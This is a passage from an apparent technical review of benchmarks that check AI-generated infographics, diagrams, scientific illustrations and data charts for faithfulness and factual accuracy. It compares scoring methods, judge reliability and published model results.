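Correcting C's bar and D's label would not raise this score. A strict judge would still answer no to the last three questions, because E has neither a bar nor a label. Adding E without correcting the other two faults would raise the score to 5/7. The number of failed questions therefore does not reliably indicate the number of faults.

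The wording of the questions matters too. The last two questions in the table contain the requested values, so the judge can compare them with the picture. IGenBench's standing requirement for encoding is looser. It concerns severe distortion, so a judge might pass a bar that is 20 per cent too tall. Its requirement for printed numbers concerns contradictions between them, and the 39 above D doesn't contradict anything else in print. The model that turns the description into questions doesn't see the data. A single wrong label could therefore go undetected unless one of the added questions happens to quote the right value.

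No question in the table covers the invented source note, because the questions come from the request, which never mentioned a source. IGenBench has the same gap throughout, since its requests leave out sources by design and its ban on superfluous items applies only to data. A model could cite a non-existent report under all 600 graphics without losing a point. A checker could close this gap by always asking whether the graphic names any source that the user did not supply.

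For the same reason, the method tests whether a graphic is faithful, but it tests whether the graphic is factual only if the questions contain facts from elsewhere.

### Two ways to add up the answers

Suppose that there are *N* graphics, and that graphic *i* has *n*ᵢ questions and passes *k*ᵢ of them. Then

question-level accuracy = (*k*₁ + … + *k*_N) / (*n*₁ + … + *n*_N),

graphic-level accuracy = (number of graphics with *k*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ) / *N*.

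Tang and colleagues call these Q-ACC and I-ACC. For the wind-power chart alone, Q-ACC is 0.57 and I-ACC is 0. If the model also drew a second chart, checked with seven questions, and made no mistakes in it, Q-ACC would rise to 11/14, or 0.79, and I-ACC to 0.5.

Easy questions raise question-level accuracy. If the wind-power request had also called for three icons, and the model had drawn them, the faulty chart would pass 7 of 10 questions instead of 4 of 7, with the same errors in its data. Graphic-level accuracy would stay at 0, but a chart whose only fault was a slightly misplaced subtitle would also score 0, the same as one with every value wrong. For someone who wants to publish a graphic without checking it, graphic-level accuracy is still the more useful number, because one wrong value may mislead a reader.

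### The results of January 2026

Tang and colleagues tested ten models:

| Model | Question-level accuracy | Graphic-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Nano Banana | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| P-Image | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Image-01 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| HiDream-I1 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
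| FLUX.1-dev | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Nano Banana Pro did far better than the other models, but about half of its graphics failed at least one check. Of the next two models, Seedream 4.5 passed more checks than GPT-Image-1.5 but produced half as many graphics that passed every check.

The ten models did worst on the data. Their average accuracy was 0.21 for completeness, 0.26 for encoding and 0.27 for ordering, compared with 0.54 for titles and 0.66 for decoration. The gap was smaller for Nano Banana Pro, which scored 0.84 for completeness and 0.98 for titles. When asked for a chart of the 15 most visited websites, with one bubble for each, it drew 16 bubbles and gave some of them the wrong colour.

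Unusual chart types were also harder. Average question-level accuracy was 0.53 for pie charts but 0.25 for bump charts, which use crossing lines to show how a ranking changes over time. The models ranked in much the same order for most chart types.

Popularity with users was only a rough guide to accuracy. GPT-Image-1.5 came third in IGenBench, but among the seven models that also appear on LMArena, a website where people vote for the model output they prefer, it was the most popular.

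### Why so few graphics pass every check

The 600 graphics have 5,259 questions, an average of about 8.8 each. If a model passes each question with probability *p*, and failures are independent, a graphic with *n* questions passes all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. For Nano Banana Pro, this gives 0.90^8.8, or about 0.40, so an error rate of one in ten is enough to make most graphics fail at least one question.

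| Model | Question-level accuracy | Graphic-level accuracy if failures were independent | Measured graphic-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.013 | 0.06 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.12 |

All three models did better than the formula predicts, which means their failures cluster, with several in some graphics and none in others. The effect is modest for Nano Banana Pro. GPT-Image-1.5 should have produced about one flawless graphic in 200, but it produced 24.

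Nano Banana Pro failed an average of 0.88 questions per graphic. All of these failures were in the 51 per cent of graphics that weren't flawless, so those graphics failed about 1.7 questions each on average. For GPT-Image-1.5 the figure is 4.5. Someone correcting a failed graphic by hand would usually have one or two things to fix with Nano Banana Pro, and about half the list with GPT-Image-1.5.

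Failures cluster partly because some requests are harder than others. The more data a request contained, the lower the models' average accuracy on it (a correlation of −0.56). Tang and colleagues found that accuracy also fell as requests got longer, most strongly for GPT-Image-1.5 (−0.55) and least for Nano Banana Pro (−0.20). This fits the table, where GPT-Image-1.5 departs furthest from the formula, presumably because it got many of the short requests entirely right and failed badly on the long ones. Failures also cluster because one fault can make a graphic fail several questions, as the missing country E does.

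This is compatible with another of their results, that failures on different types of question are only weakly correlated. They found correlations of at most 0.21, most of them below 0.10, and concluded that the ten types are largely independent. But weak correlations can have a large effect when a graphic has to pass eight or nine questions. Suppose that GPT-Image-1.5 gets 12 per cent of graphics entirely right, and passes each question on the rest with a probability of 0.49. Its question-level accuracy is then 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.49 = 0.55 and its graphic-level accuracy is 0.12, which both match the measured values. The correlation between any two answers in this example is only 0.11.

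If failures are independent, the formula implies that a model would need to pass 98.8 per cent of questions for nine out of ten graphics to be flawless with 8.8 questions per graphic, and 99.5 per cent with 20. At that level, the judge's mistakes start to matter. If the judge wrongly failed 2 per cent of correct answers, a model that never made an error would get a graphic-level accuracy of 0.84 with 8.8 questions per graphic.

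### Comparing the picture with an original

Tang and colleagues tried replacing the questions with four standard measures of how closely each generated picture resembles the real infographic described in its request. None of the measures worked well.

The best-known measure of image similarity uses CLIP, a neural network that turns a picture into a long list of numbers representing its content. Two pictures count as similar if their lists are. Nano Banana Pro and Z-Image-Turbo both scored 0.80 on this measure, although their question-level accuracies were 0.90 and 0.35. FLUX.1-dev ranked first on PSNR, which compares two pictures pixel by pixel, but passed the fewest questions. Image-01 tied for first on SSIM, which compares local patterns of light and dark, but failed 87 per cent of its questions.

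The measures were also poor at telling individual good graphics from bad ones. CLIP similarity correlated at 0.30 with the share of questions a graphic passed. LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person, correlated at 0.22 in the expected direction. The other two measures had correlations below 0.1.

An incorrect graphic may look almost the same as the original, while a correct one may look quite different because the request doesn't specify colours or fonts. If the wind-power chart is 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 tall, with bars 60 pixels wide, the 36 pixels of extra height on C's bar change 2,160 pixels, or about 0.2 per cent of the picture. Moving the whole chart 40 pixels to the right would change many more pixels without making any of its claims false.

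### Infographics published after the models

The 600 originals were already online when the companies trained their models, so a model might reproduce an infographic that it had seen. To test for this, Tang and colleagues wrote requests from 100 infographics that Visual Capitalist had published after the models came out. Most models scored about the same as before. GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 0.52 to 0.29. (The starting point is slightly below the 0.55 in the main results.)

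A fall of 23 points over 100 graphics is too large to put down to chance. Tang and colleagues take it as a sign that the model may have been trained on some of the older infographics. But the new set comes from a single publisher, so it also differs in other ways. If its requests are longer, GPT-Image-1.5's score would be expected to fall the most, because that model handles long requests worst. The other models' scores held steady, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

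Models released after January pose a further problem, because their developers could have seen the benchmark itself. Tang and colleagues plan to keep adding new material, which would help.

### Scores for newer models

The January 2026 ranking is out of date because developers have since tested several newer models on the same questions. The most useful collection of results is in *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), a September technical report on an open-weight model. The figure for Nano Banana 2 comes from a model card that SenseNova published in May for an earlier model.

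| Model | Question-level accuracy | Graphic-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (January result) | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| SenseNova-U1.5, with prompt enhancement | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 0.73 | 0.17 |

In prompt enhancement, a language model rewrites the request in more detail before the image model draws it. Without this step, SenseNova-U1.5 scored 0.62 and 0.08. Neither source includes Images 2.5, Images 2.6 or Nano Banana 2.1, so the table doesn't show how the newest models compare. *InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.93 and 0.59 for a system that combines an image model with code for exact text and charts.

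Nano Banana Pro, from November 2025, still comes first, but the other models have improved a good deal. Seedream 4.5 was second in January with a question-level accuracy of 0.61, which would put it last in this table.

Nano Banana Pro's lead over GPT Image 2 comes almost entirely from one type of question. GPT Image 2 did as well or better on eight of the ten types and was one point behind on legends, but on encoding it scored 0.61 to Nano Banana Pro's 0.86. Because every chart has an encoding question, GPT Image 2's graphic-level accuracy would be limited to roughly 0.6 even if it scored perfectly on every other type.

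This comparison is open to some doubt. *SenseNova-U1.5* gives Nano Banana Pro the same figures as in January in every column, so the SenseNova team seems to have copied them instead of running the test again. In January, all ten models scored higher on encoding than on completeness, but in the six sets of results that the SenseNova team added, completeness is higher by 4 to 28 points. The newer models may have improved more at including all the data than at drawing it to scale. But a different judge, or a newer version of the same one, could also produce this pattern, and in that case part of Nano Banana Pro's lead would come from more lenient grading.

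Developers can also train a model on the kind of request that a benchmark uses. In May, SenseNova released a version of its earlier model with extra training for infographics. The new version's question-level accuracy was 0.70, up from 0.51 for the earlier one. Several sample requests on SenseNova's model card begin with "Create an infographic that" and end with the data, introduced by "The given data is", exactly as the requests in IGenBench do. This suggests that the model had practice with requests in this form, though not necessarily that it trained on the test questions. Its gain may be smaller for users who write their requests differently.

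### Partial credit and questions about facts

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *BizGenEval*, use the same method for slides, web pages, posters, charts and scientific figures. They wrote 400 requests with 20 questions each, ten easy and ten hard. To save money, they have the judge answer all 20 at once. The score for each set of ten is

score = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × number of errors).

A graphic with one error scores 0.8, and one with five or more scores 0. This score lies between the two accuracies, which would be 0.9 and 0 for a graphic with one error. It distinguishes a graphic with one error from a graphic with four, and many easy passes can't make up for several failures.

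Charts and scientific figures were harder than the other kinds of picture. On the hard questions, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 28 out of 100 for both and 41 for slides. Nano Banana Pro scored 73 for charts, 74 for scientific figures and 82 for slides. *SenseNova-U1.5* reports that GPT Image 2 has since overtaken Nano Banana Pro on the hard questions as a whole, by 82 to 77, so these two models rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks.

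A quarter of the requests in *BizGenEval* test knowledge by leaving out an important fact, and the judge checks whether the picture gets it right. One calls for a slide about "elephant toothpaste", a classroom experiment that produces a column of foam, with a table of catalysts and their reaction rates. The request doesn't mention that manganese dioxide works faster than yeast, but the people who wrote the questions knew it. Yes/no questions can therefore test whether a graphic is factually correct if someone has established the facts beforehand. That is feasible for 100 requests about school chemistry or art history, but much harder when a user asks for an infographic on a subject that neither the user nor the checker knows well.

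### Correct text in an incorrect picture

*InfoSceneBench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these tests, dating from November. It grades 16 models, including Nano Banana 2.1, on 281 requests for posters, receipts, signs and screens as well as technical graphics. Each picture gets four separate marks out of 100 for its text, attributes such as colour, layout, and whether labels, values and parts are correctly matched.

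The marks combine several of the methods described so far. For the text mark, a text-recognition program reads the words, and edit distance measures how far they are from the requested ones. For each of the other three marks, a judge answers five questions on a scale from 0 to 4, so a nearly correct detail earns most of the points. The judge also separately compares the picture with the full request and scores each of the four aspects, including the text. These scores make up half of each mark and may reflect faults that none of the questions cover. The text-recognition half of the text mark still has no penalty for superfluous words, so an invented source note doesn't lower that half.

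Xu and colleagues set a pass mark of 90. Averaged over the models, 33 per cent of pictures passed on any one of the four marks and 11 per cent passed on all four. GPT Image 2 did best, with 56 per cent of its pictures passing on all four. It also had the highest average mark, at 94, ahead of Nano Banana 2.1 with 88. Nano Banana Pro, the leader in IGenBench, came ninth with 82. The order of the models can evidently change a good deal with the requests and the way of marking, so a test made of charts is a better guide for a user who wants charts in particular.

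The results also show that correct text is weak evidence that the rest of a picture is right. Of the 1,057 pictures that passed on text, 519 failed on at least one of the other marks. For GPT Image 2, the figure was 40 out of 197. In one example, the label for the highest temperature in a chart is legible but points to a data point with a different value, an error that text recognition alone would miss.

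## Checking diagrams and scientific illustrations

A diagram of the water cycle usually contains no values to read back, and there is rarely a data table behind it. Its main claims are about relations, such as the sun's heat causing evaporation, vapour condensing into clouds, and rain running off into the sea. Two correct versions may look quite different, since one designer might draw a landscape with the sea on the left and another might draw a ring of labelled boxes.

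The request often leaves out the facts needed to check the diagram. For example, "draw the water cycle" doesn't include the fact that water evaporates before it condenses, so questions derived from the request can't test whether the arrows point the right way. A checker therefore needs a list of what the diagram should contain, which can come from a reference picture, an expert or a language model. Errors in that list lead to errors in the verdict.

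### A diagram as a graph

*MMMG* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) represents a diagram as a mathematical graph, in which the points are entities, such as evaporation or a cloud, and the connections are relations between them. Each relation has a direction and is one of six kinds: one entity can cause, contain, require, define or logically entail another, or come before it in time.

The benchmark has 4,456 pairs of a request and a reference picture, from ten disciplines and six levels of education, preschool to PhD. The requests are short, averaging 13 to 18 tokens (words or parts of words), so the model has to work out most of the content itself. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 builds each reference graph by listing the entities and relations from the request and the reference picture, and experts then check the list. Preschool graphs average about six entities and four relations, and PhD graphs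 average about eight or nine entities and eight relations.

To grade a generated picture, o3 first describes it in detail. It then goes through the reference list and answers yes or no for each entity and relation, with instructions to answer no if something is unclear or only implied. The entities and relations marked yes form the graph of the generated picture.

Graph edit distance (GED) is the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into another, much as edit distance is for words. A change here adds, removes or replaces an entity or a relation. Luo and colleagues scale the distance to lie between 0 and 1 and define

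fidelity = 1 − GED(generated graph, reference graph).

They multiply this by a clarity score, which depends on the number *n* of separate regions that a segmentation program and a text detector find in the picture:

clarity = 1 if *n* ≤ 70, (160 − *n*) / 90 if 70 < *n* < 160, and 0 if *n* ≥ 160.

The product is the MMMG-Score, usually multiplied by 100. The formula leaves open how they scale the distance, but most of their published examples for one request fit division by the total number of entities and relations in the two graphs. If the reference has *r* items and the judge finds *c* of them, then

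fidelity = 1 − (*r* − *c*) / (*r* + *c*) = 2*c* / (*r* + *c*).

This is the F1 score from chart-to-table extraction with precision fixed at 1.

### A water cycle with one arrow reversed

Suppose the reference graph for a water cycle has nine items. Five are entities: heat, evaporation, condensation, rain and runoff. The other four are relations: heat causes evaporation, evaporation comes before condensation, condensation before rain, and rain before runoff.

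A model draws and labels all five entities but reverses the arrow between condensation and rain, so that rain seems to turn into cloud. The judge finds eight of the nine items, and fidelity is 16/17, or 0.94. The table compares this picture with some others:

| Picture | Items found | Regions | Fidelity | Clarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One arrow reversed | 8 | 40 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
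| The same arrow missing | 8 | 40 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Condensation missing, with both its arrows | 6 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Correct, plus an invented arrow from runoff to heat | 9 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, with many separate raindrops | 9 | 106 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The reversed arrow lowers the score by the same amount as the missing one, even though a reversed arrow misleads the reader and a missing one leaves a gap. The invented arrow doesn't lower the score at all. Both results occur because the judge only checks off items on the reference list, so a wrong addition never enters the graph. A checker that extracted everything in the picture would find two differences for the reversed arrow, one relation to remove and one to add, and fidelity would be 1 − 2/18, or 0.89. The invented arrow would lower fidelity to 0.95.

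The raindrops lowered the score far more than any of these errors. The clarity score is crude, but without it a model can rank highly with pictures that are hard to read. On fidelity alone, a model called Infinity scored 38 out of 100, second to GPT-4o among the 16 models in the first version of the study. Many of its pictures were so cluttered and distorted that people would struggle to read them, and the clarity score halved its result to 19.

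### Results for 2025 and the trouble with relations

GPT-4o led the published comparison of 21 models with a score of 50.20, ahead of the original Nano Banana (45.73) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (29.31). GPT-4o's score fell from 65 for preschool diagrams to 39 at PhD level. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because, according to the news list in the project's code repository, MMMGBench, Nano Banana Pro had taken the lead by 29 November 2025, and developers have released several stronger models since.

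Luo and colleagues sorted the pictures that scored 0.5 or less by their main fault. For HiDream-I1, an open model with a score of 28, missing or unclear entities accounted for 70 per cent of these pictures and faulty relations for 28 per cent. For GPT-4o, entities accounted for 47 per cent and relations for 53 per cent. A model that can draw and label the parts can still fail to connect them. One of GPT-4o's drawings of a motor, for example, looked clear and coherent but didn't show how energy flowed through the machine.

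The MMMG-Score agrees fairly well with expert opinion. Its correlation with more than 1,200 expert ratings was 0.88, compared with 0.70 for a judge that graded the pictures directly. The comparison also included FID, a measure that works only on whole sets of pictures, so the correlations appear to be between averages. They support using the score to rank models, but are weaker evidence that it can grade a single diagram.

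### When the judge or the reference is wrong

The original reference pictures should get full marks, since the reference graphs describe them. When the researchers ran the judge on these pictures, average fidelity was 0.93, so a perfect diagram would lose several points on average because the judge overlooks something. Experts also scored 480 generated pictures, and their average score differed from the judge's by less than 1.5 points within each discipline and level, though errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such averages. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that o3 still has difficulty when a picture should contain dozens of entities and relations.

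In one published example, about heat and the water cycle, GPT-4o's picture has every item that HiDream-I1's has and one more correct relation, yet its fidelity score is lower, at 0.60 against 0.67. Dividing by the size of the two graphs would give it 0.80.

Reference graphs can also be wrong, even after experts have checked them. The paper's example graph of a neuron lists the dendrites as containing the cell body. Dendrites are branches that grow out of the cell body, so an accurate drawing would fail this item. The relations are also not defined entirely consistently. The instructions for building the graphs reserve "entails" for strict logical implication, but the judge's instructions give a boiler connected to a turbine as an example of it.

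An incomplete reference is harder to notice. If the graph for the water cycle omits groundwater, a diagram without groundwater can get full marks, and one that includes it gets no credit for it. The choice of reference pictures may also favour some models. People designed 77 per cent of them, according to the paper, and the only other source it describes is GPT-4o. If the rest came from GPT-4o, which ranked first, that model supplied part of the standard it was judged against.

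### Natural-science illustrations, item by item

*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) introduces a benchmark that counts additions. It uses 1,300 illustrations from Nature Portfolio journals, covering physics and materials, geography and ecology, and biology and medicine. It excludes charts and microscope images. Experts with PhDs wrote a request for each illustration, and GPT-5.4 rewrote it in a more structured form. Each model draws every illustration twice, once from each version of the request.

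GPT-5.4 also broke each original illustration into small items, which experts corrected. An item can be text, an object, a relation or a feature of the layout. The benchmark separates items that the request mentions from those that appear only in the original. Illustrations have 41 to 68 required items on average, depending on their subject and number of panels, and nearly half of these items are relations.

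The judge gives partial credit. For a relation, the score is

*s* × (0.5 × *t* + 0.5 × *d*),

where *s* is 1 if the picture satisfies the relation at all, *t* is 1 if it is of the right type and *d* is 1 if it has the right direction. The reversed arrow in the water cycle would therefore score 0.5 if the judge regards the relation as present but backwards, and 0 if it regards it as violated. Text has to match exactly to score anything, and it gets full marks only if it is also readable and attached to the right part.

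The item scores feed into three results. Faithfulness is the average score for required items, and enrichment is the average for items found only in the original. Precision is the share of items in the generated picture that are supported, meaning that they match something in the request or the original. Six of the nine models, tested in April 2026, scored as follows:

| Model | Required text | Required relations | Faithfulness | Enrichment | Precision |
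|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The models did much better on objects and layout, which are also part of faithfulness. GPT Image 2 scored 0.81 for objects and 0.89 for layout. A single-panel biology illustration has 32 required relations on average, so at a rate of 0.57 GPT Image 2 would miss the equivalent of about 14 of them. Such a drawing may look professional but be useless for explaining a mechanism.

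The text scores are surprisingly low for models that can print a title almost perfectly. Scientific labels are harder than titles, but the strict marking probably also lowers the scores. If the original has "water vapour" and the model prints "vapour", it gets no credit.

Precision measures agreement with the request and the original, so it is closer to faithfulness than to factual accuracy. GPT Image 2 scored 0.48 for text alone, which means that about half the text items in its pictures matched neither. Some of these may be inventions, but others may be misspelt versions of the right label or true additions. An arrow can also be correct but unsupported, such as one from a lake to the clouds when the original shows evaporation only from the sea.

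Half of an object's score depends on whether the picture has the right number of that object, and the other half depends on its rough position. A good drawing that puts the sea on the other side may therefore also lose points for every object in a different position.

Three experts rated 1,080 of the generated pictures using the same item lists as the judge. The rank correlation between their scores and GPT-5.4's was 0.89 for faithfulness, 0.84 for enrichment and 0.88 for precision. This is good evidence that the judge can identify what is in a picture. The comparison doesn't test the lists, because the experts used them too.

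Rewriting the requests barely changed GPT Image 2's faithfulness score but raised the score of HunyuanImage-3.0, a weaker model, from 0.36 to 0.46. It lowered GPT Image 2's precision from 0.72 to 0.69 and raised Nano Banana Pro's from 0.71 to 0.75.

### A specification without a reference picture

Chen (2026), in *Can AI Draw Science?*, uses hand-written specifications instead of reference pictures, which avoids the problem of alternative layouts. Each of the 32 tasks pairs a request with a specification that lists the labels, parts and relations any correct drawing must have. The specification also covers things to avoid and the conventions of the discipline, such as drawing a cell membrane as a double layer. The tasks cover ten disciplines and eight types of figure, including mechanisms, flowcharts and laboratory apparatus.

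Half of the weight in the overall score depends on text and structure, at 30 and 20 per cent. The parts and relations count for another 30 per cent and the conventions for 20. For the text score, a program looks for each required label among the words in the picture:

text score = 0.7 × share of labels found + 0.3 × (1 − average character error rate).

A label counts as found if its normalised edit distance from a word in the picture is below 0.30. This threshold is too loose for scientific names. One task concerns a signalling pathway in which the enzyme PI3K turns the molecule PIP2 into PIP3. The two names differ in one character out of four, so their distance is 0.25. A drawing that printed PIP2 in both places would get credit for both labels, and if the other seven labels were right, its text score would be 0.99. Only the separate check on parts and relations could catch the mistake.

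The results so far come from a pilot with eight tasks, one for each type of figure. Three systems drew each figure twice, and GPT-4o and a Gemini model scored everything except the text. SciDraw AI, a commercial platform for scientific illustration, scored 0.91 overall, ahead of Qwen-Image with 0.64 and Ideogram v3 with 0.57. SciDraw AI scored lowest on text, at 0.74, and scored 0.98 on everything else.

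The SciDraw-Bench pilot is weak evidence that specialised software draws scientific figures better. The benchmark shares the SciDraw name with the winning product, SciDraw AI, which adds its own instructions to the request and passes it to an image model that the operator can change. Its lead may therefore come from the instructions or from a better underlying model. The pilot didn't test GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana Pro on their own, and Chen notes that strong commercial models can match the platform on several types of figure.

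The scoring is also unproven. The two judges' marks correlated at only 0.58 to 0.63, and scores as high as 0.98 leave little room to tell good systems apart. A comparison with human experts was still under way when the paper appeared in June. For now, the hand-written specifications are the more useful contribution, although they too depend on one person's view of what a correct figure must contain.

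### Facts that the request leaves out

Writing a specification by hand for every new request is impractical. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) automates this step with a chain of language models and vision-language models. Its pictures mostly show objects, historical scenes and products, but some show scientific subjects such as molecules.

Suppose the request is "a molecule of ethanol". A language model first proposes facts a correct picture must show: two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, joined in the right order. A vision-language model separately lists what it can see in a real reference picture. Another language model call then combines the two lists. It can add a fact the first list missed, and it removes anything the request doesn't require or that nobody could check by looking.

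A fact check should also not treat conventions as facts. Textbooks often draw oxygen atoms in red, but a picture with blue oxygen atoms isn't false. Facts can depend on the date. The Statue of Liberty is green today, but a picture set in 1890 should show it as brown copper.

Each remaining fact becomes one question to which the right answer is yes. The questions start with the identity of the subject, then move to its main parts and finally to fine details. Where possible, they avoid naming the subject, for example by asking whether "the main object" is on the table, so that one error doesn't cause several failures. The judge answers yes, no or unknown, worth 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively, and the score is the average. An illegible detail therefore earns half a mark, which is fair when a photograph was taken from an awkward angle but generous when a diagram is blurred.

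T2I-FactualBench, which Ziwei Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses real pictures to check features that the request doesn't mention. Lim and colleagues object that the benchmark isn't designed to separate facts from common expectations or drawing conventions. A checker with this weakness could mark the blue oxygen atoms as an error because the reference picture shows them in red.

To test their own checker, they gave it pairs of pictures for the same request, one real and one generated. It passes a pair if it scores the real picture at least as high as the generated one. They compared it with two earlier checkers: VQAScore, which uses a model's probability of answering yes to a single question about the whole request, and FineGRAIN, which looks for 27 kinds of failure. The table gives the share of pairs that each passed:

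| Set of requests | Pairs | VQAScore | FineGRAIN | FAGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 99 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| History | 99 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Products | 50 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Culture | 30 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Single objects from T2I-FactualBench | 100 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

FAGER did best on every set, but the test counts ties as correct, because a generated picture may be as accurate as a real one. Even a checker that gave every picture the same score would pass every pair. FAGER and FineGRAIN are more likely to produce ties than VQAScore, whose probabilities are rarely identical, so part of FAGER's lead over VQAScore may come from the scoring rule. Reporting ties separately would show whether it does.

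The real pictures may also have an unfair advantage. For the culture set, the researchers chose one real picture per request, and they seem to have used it both as a source of facts for the questions and as the real picture in the test, so the questions are likely to suit it. A small comparison with human judgments only partly avoids the problem of ties in the checkers' scores, but it also favours FAGER, which agreed with five annotators on 80 per cent of ten product pairs and 90 per cent of ten culture pairs. FineGRAIN agreed with them on 40 and 80 per cent.

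Science was the hardest set, with the generated picture scoring higher than the real one in 27 per cent of pairs. Some failures are due more to the real picture than to the checker. In an example from outside science, one question was whether the station name "Alexanderplatz" was visible. The real photograph lost marks because the name was unreadable, while the generated picture showed it clearly.

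FAGER can also turn failed questions into instructions for an image editor. After one round of edits, FLUX.1-dev's average score on the culture set rose from 60 to 89 out of 100. But the same checker chose the corrections and graded the results, so any fact missing from its list could stay wrong without affecting the score.

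## Checking a chart's numbers against their sources

The user in the wind-power example supplied five values, so a checker could compare the picture with them. Many users instead attach a long report, or just name a topic, and leave the model to find the numbers, do any arithmetic and draw the result. If the model copies a number from the wrong row of a table, a plotting program will plot that wrong number accurately, and comparing the chart with the model's own data won't reveal the error.

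*DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors "hidden hallucinations". To find them, a checker has to go back to the documents.

### Extracting, calculating and drawing

Suppose that a user attaches a long energy report and asks for a bar chart of the growth in wind power from 2020 to 2025. For country B, the report gives 50 in 2020 and 60 in 2025, so growth was 20 per cent. The model has to extract the two values, calculate the growth and draw the bar, and it can fail at any of these stages:

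| Stage | Mistake | Label for B | Bar for B | Visible in the chart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Takes 40, from the row below, as the 2020 value | 50% | 50 | No |
| Calculate | Divides the increase by the 2025 value | 17% | 17 | No |
| Draw | Makes the bar too tall | 20% | 24 | Yes |

DeepChart tests the stages separately. It has 724 chart requests, some paired with several versions of the same documents, for a total of 1,482 tasks. For each request, experts recorded the source values, wrote a script to calculate the values to plot, and drew a correct chart. The model being tested is given only the documents and the request. It writes a script containing the values it extracted and its calculations. Running the script saves one list of source values and one of calculated values. The model then receives both lists and writes a second program to draw the chart.

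Each stage has its own score. The source score is the F1 between the model's source values and the experts', and the calculation score is the F1 for the calculated values. Both are 0 if the script fails to produce usable lists. For the drawing, a judge answers yes/no questions about whether the finished chart has the requested form, whether the trends and the order of the items look right, and whether the text is legible. The visual score is the share of yes answers, or 0 if there is no picture.

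Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions from the experts' charts and was instructed to avoid exact values, so a chart in which every number is 30 per cent too high could pass all of them. On 180 charts, the judge's answers matched those of human annotators 94 per cent of the time, but this only shows that it reliably judges a chart's appearance, which hidden errors don't change.

### Papers, company filings and market reports

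The documents come from three domains. The academic tasks use scientific papers, and the finance tasks use 10-K filings, the annual reports that American companies submit to their regulator. The third domain, which Tang, Dong and colleagues call "Ecosystem", consists of market reports about start-up companies, supplied as page images. The table gives the average scores of eight models:

| Documents supplied | Average length | Source score | Calculation score | Visual score |
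|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic: experimental data only | 6,000 tokens | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Academic: data and full paper | 81,000 tokens | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Finance: relevant tables only | 35,000 tokens | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Finance: tables and nearby text | 138,000 tokens | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Finance: whole filings | 707,000 tokens | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Ecosystem: whole reports | 218 pages | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

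In the academic tasks, the models found most of the source values but got few of the calculated ones right. Finding the values was relatively easy because the experts had inserted the data behind each chart into the text. One request is for a chart of stressed mice's preference for sugar water before and after a dose of ketamine. The model has to calculate each group's average and standard error, and the statistical significance of the differences. If it draws standard deviations instead of standard errors, the chart will still look normal.

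The finance tasks require longer chains of arithmetic. One asks for Amazon's cash conversion cycle, roughly the number of days between paying suppliers and receiving money from customers:

cycle = 365 × (average inventory / cost of sales + average receivables / revenue − average payables / cost of sales).

Each average combines the balances at the start and end of a year, so a model that misreads the inventory at the end of 2020 gets the results for both 2020 and 2021 wrong. Analysts also calculate such indicators in several accepted ways. Some use the year-end balance instead of an average, and a model that did so would lose marks for a defensible choice.

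The averages include tasks on which a model produced nothing, so a source score of 0.39 doesn't mean that 61 per cent of the numbers were false. The clearest evidence of hidden errors comes from models whose programs nearly always ran. Gemini 3 Pro drew a chart for 98 per cent of the Ecosystem tasks and had a visual score of 0.74, but its source score was 0.20 and its calculation score was 0.45. Claude 4.5 Opus drew a chart for every task with whole filings, but its calculation score was 0.12.

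Some failures occur because a model misunderstands which numbers the request calls for. A 10-K filing covers two or three years, so the researchers left out filings that largely repeated others. For the Amazon chart, which runs from 2016 to 2024, they supplied every second filing. In one of the published failures, a model took the years of the filings for the years covered by the data. The same mistake with Amazon might produce a chart with only five of the nine years. Checking each plotted number against the filings would reveal no errors, but the calculation score would reflect the four missing years, with a precision of 1, a recall of 5/9 and an F1 of 0.71. In another failure, on a market report, a model plotted the first entries mentioned in the text instead of the top-ranked ones.

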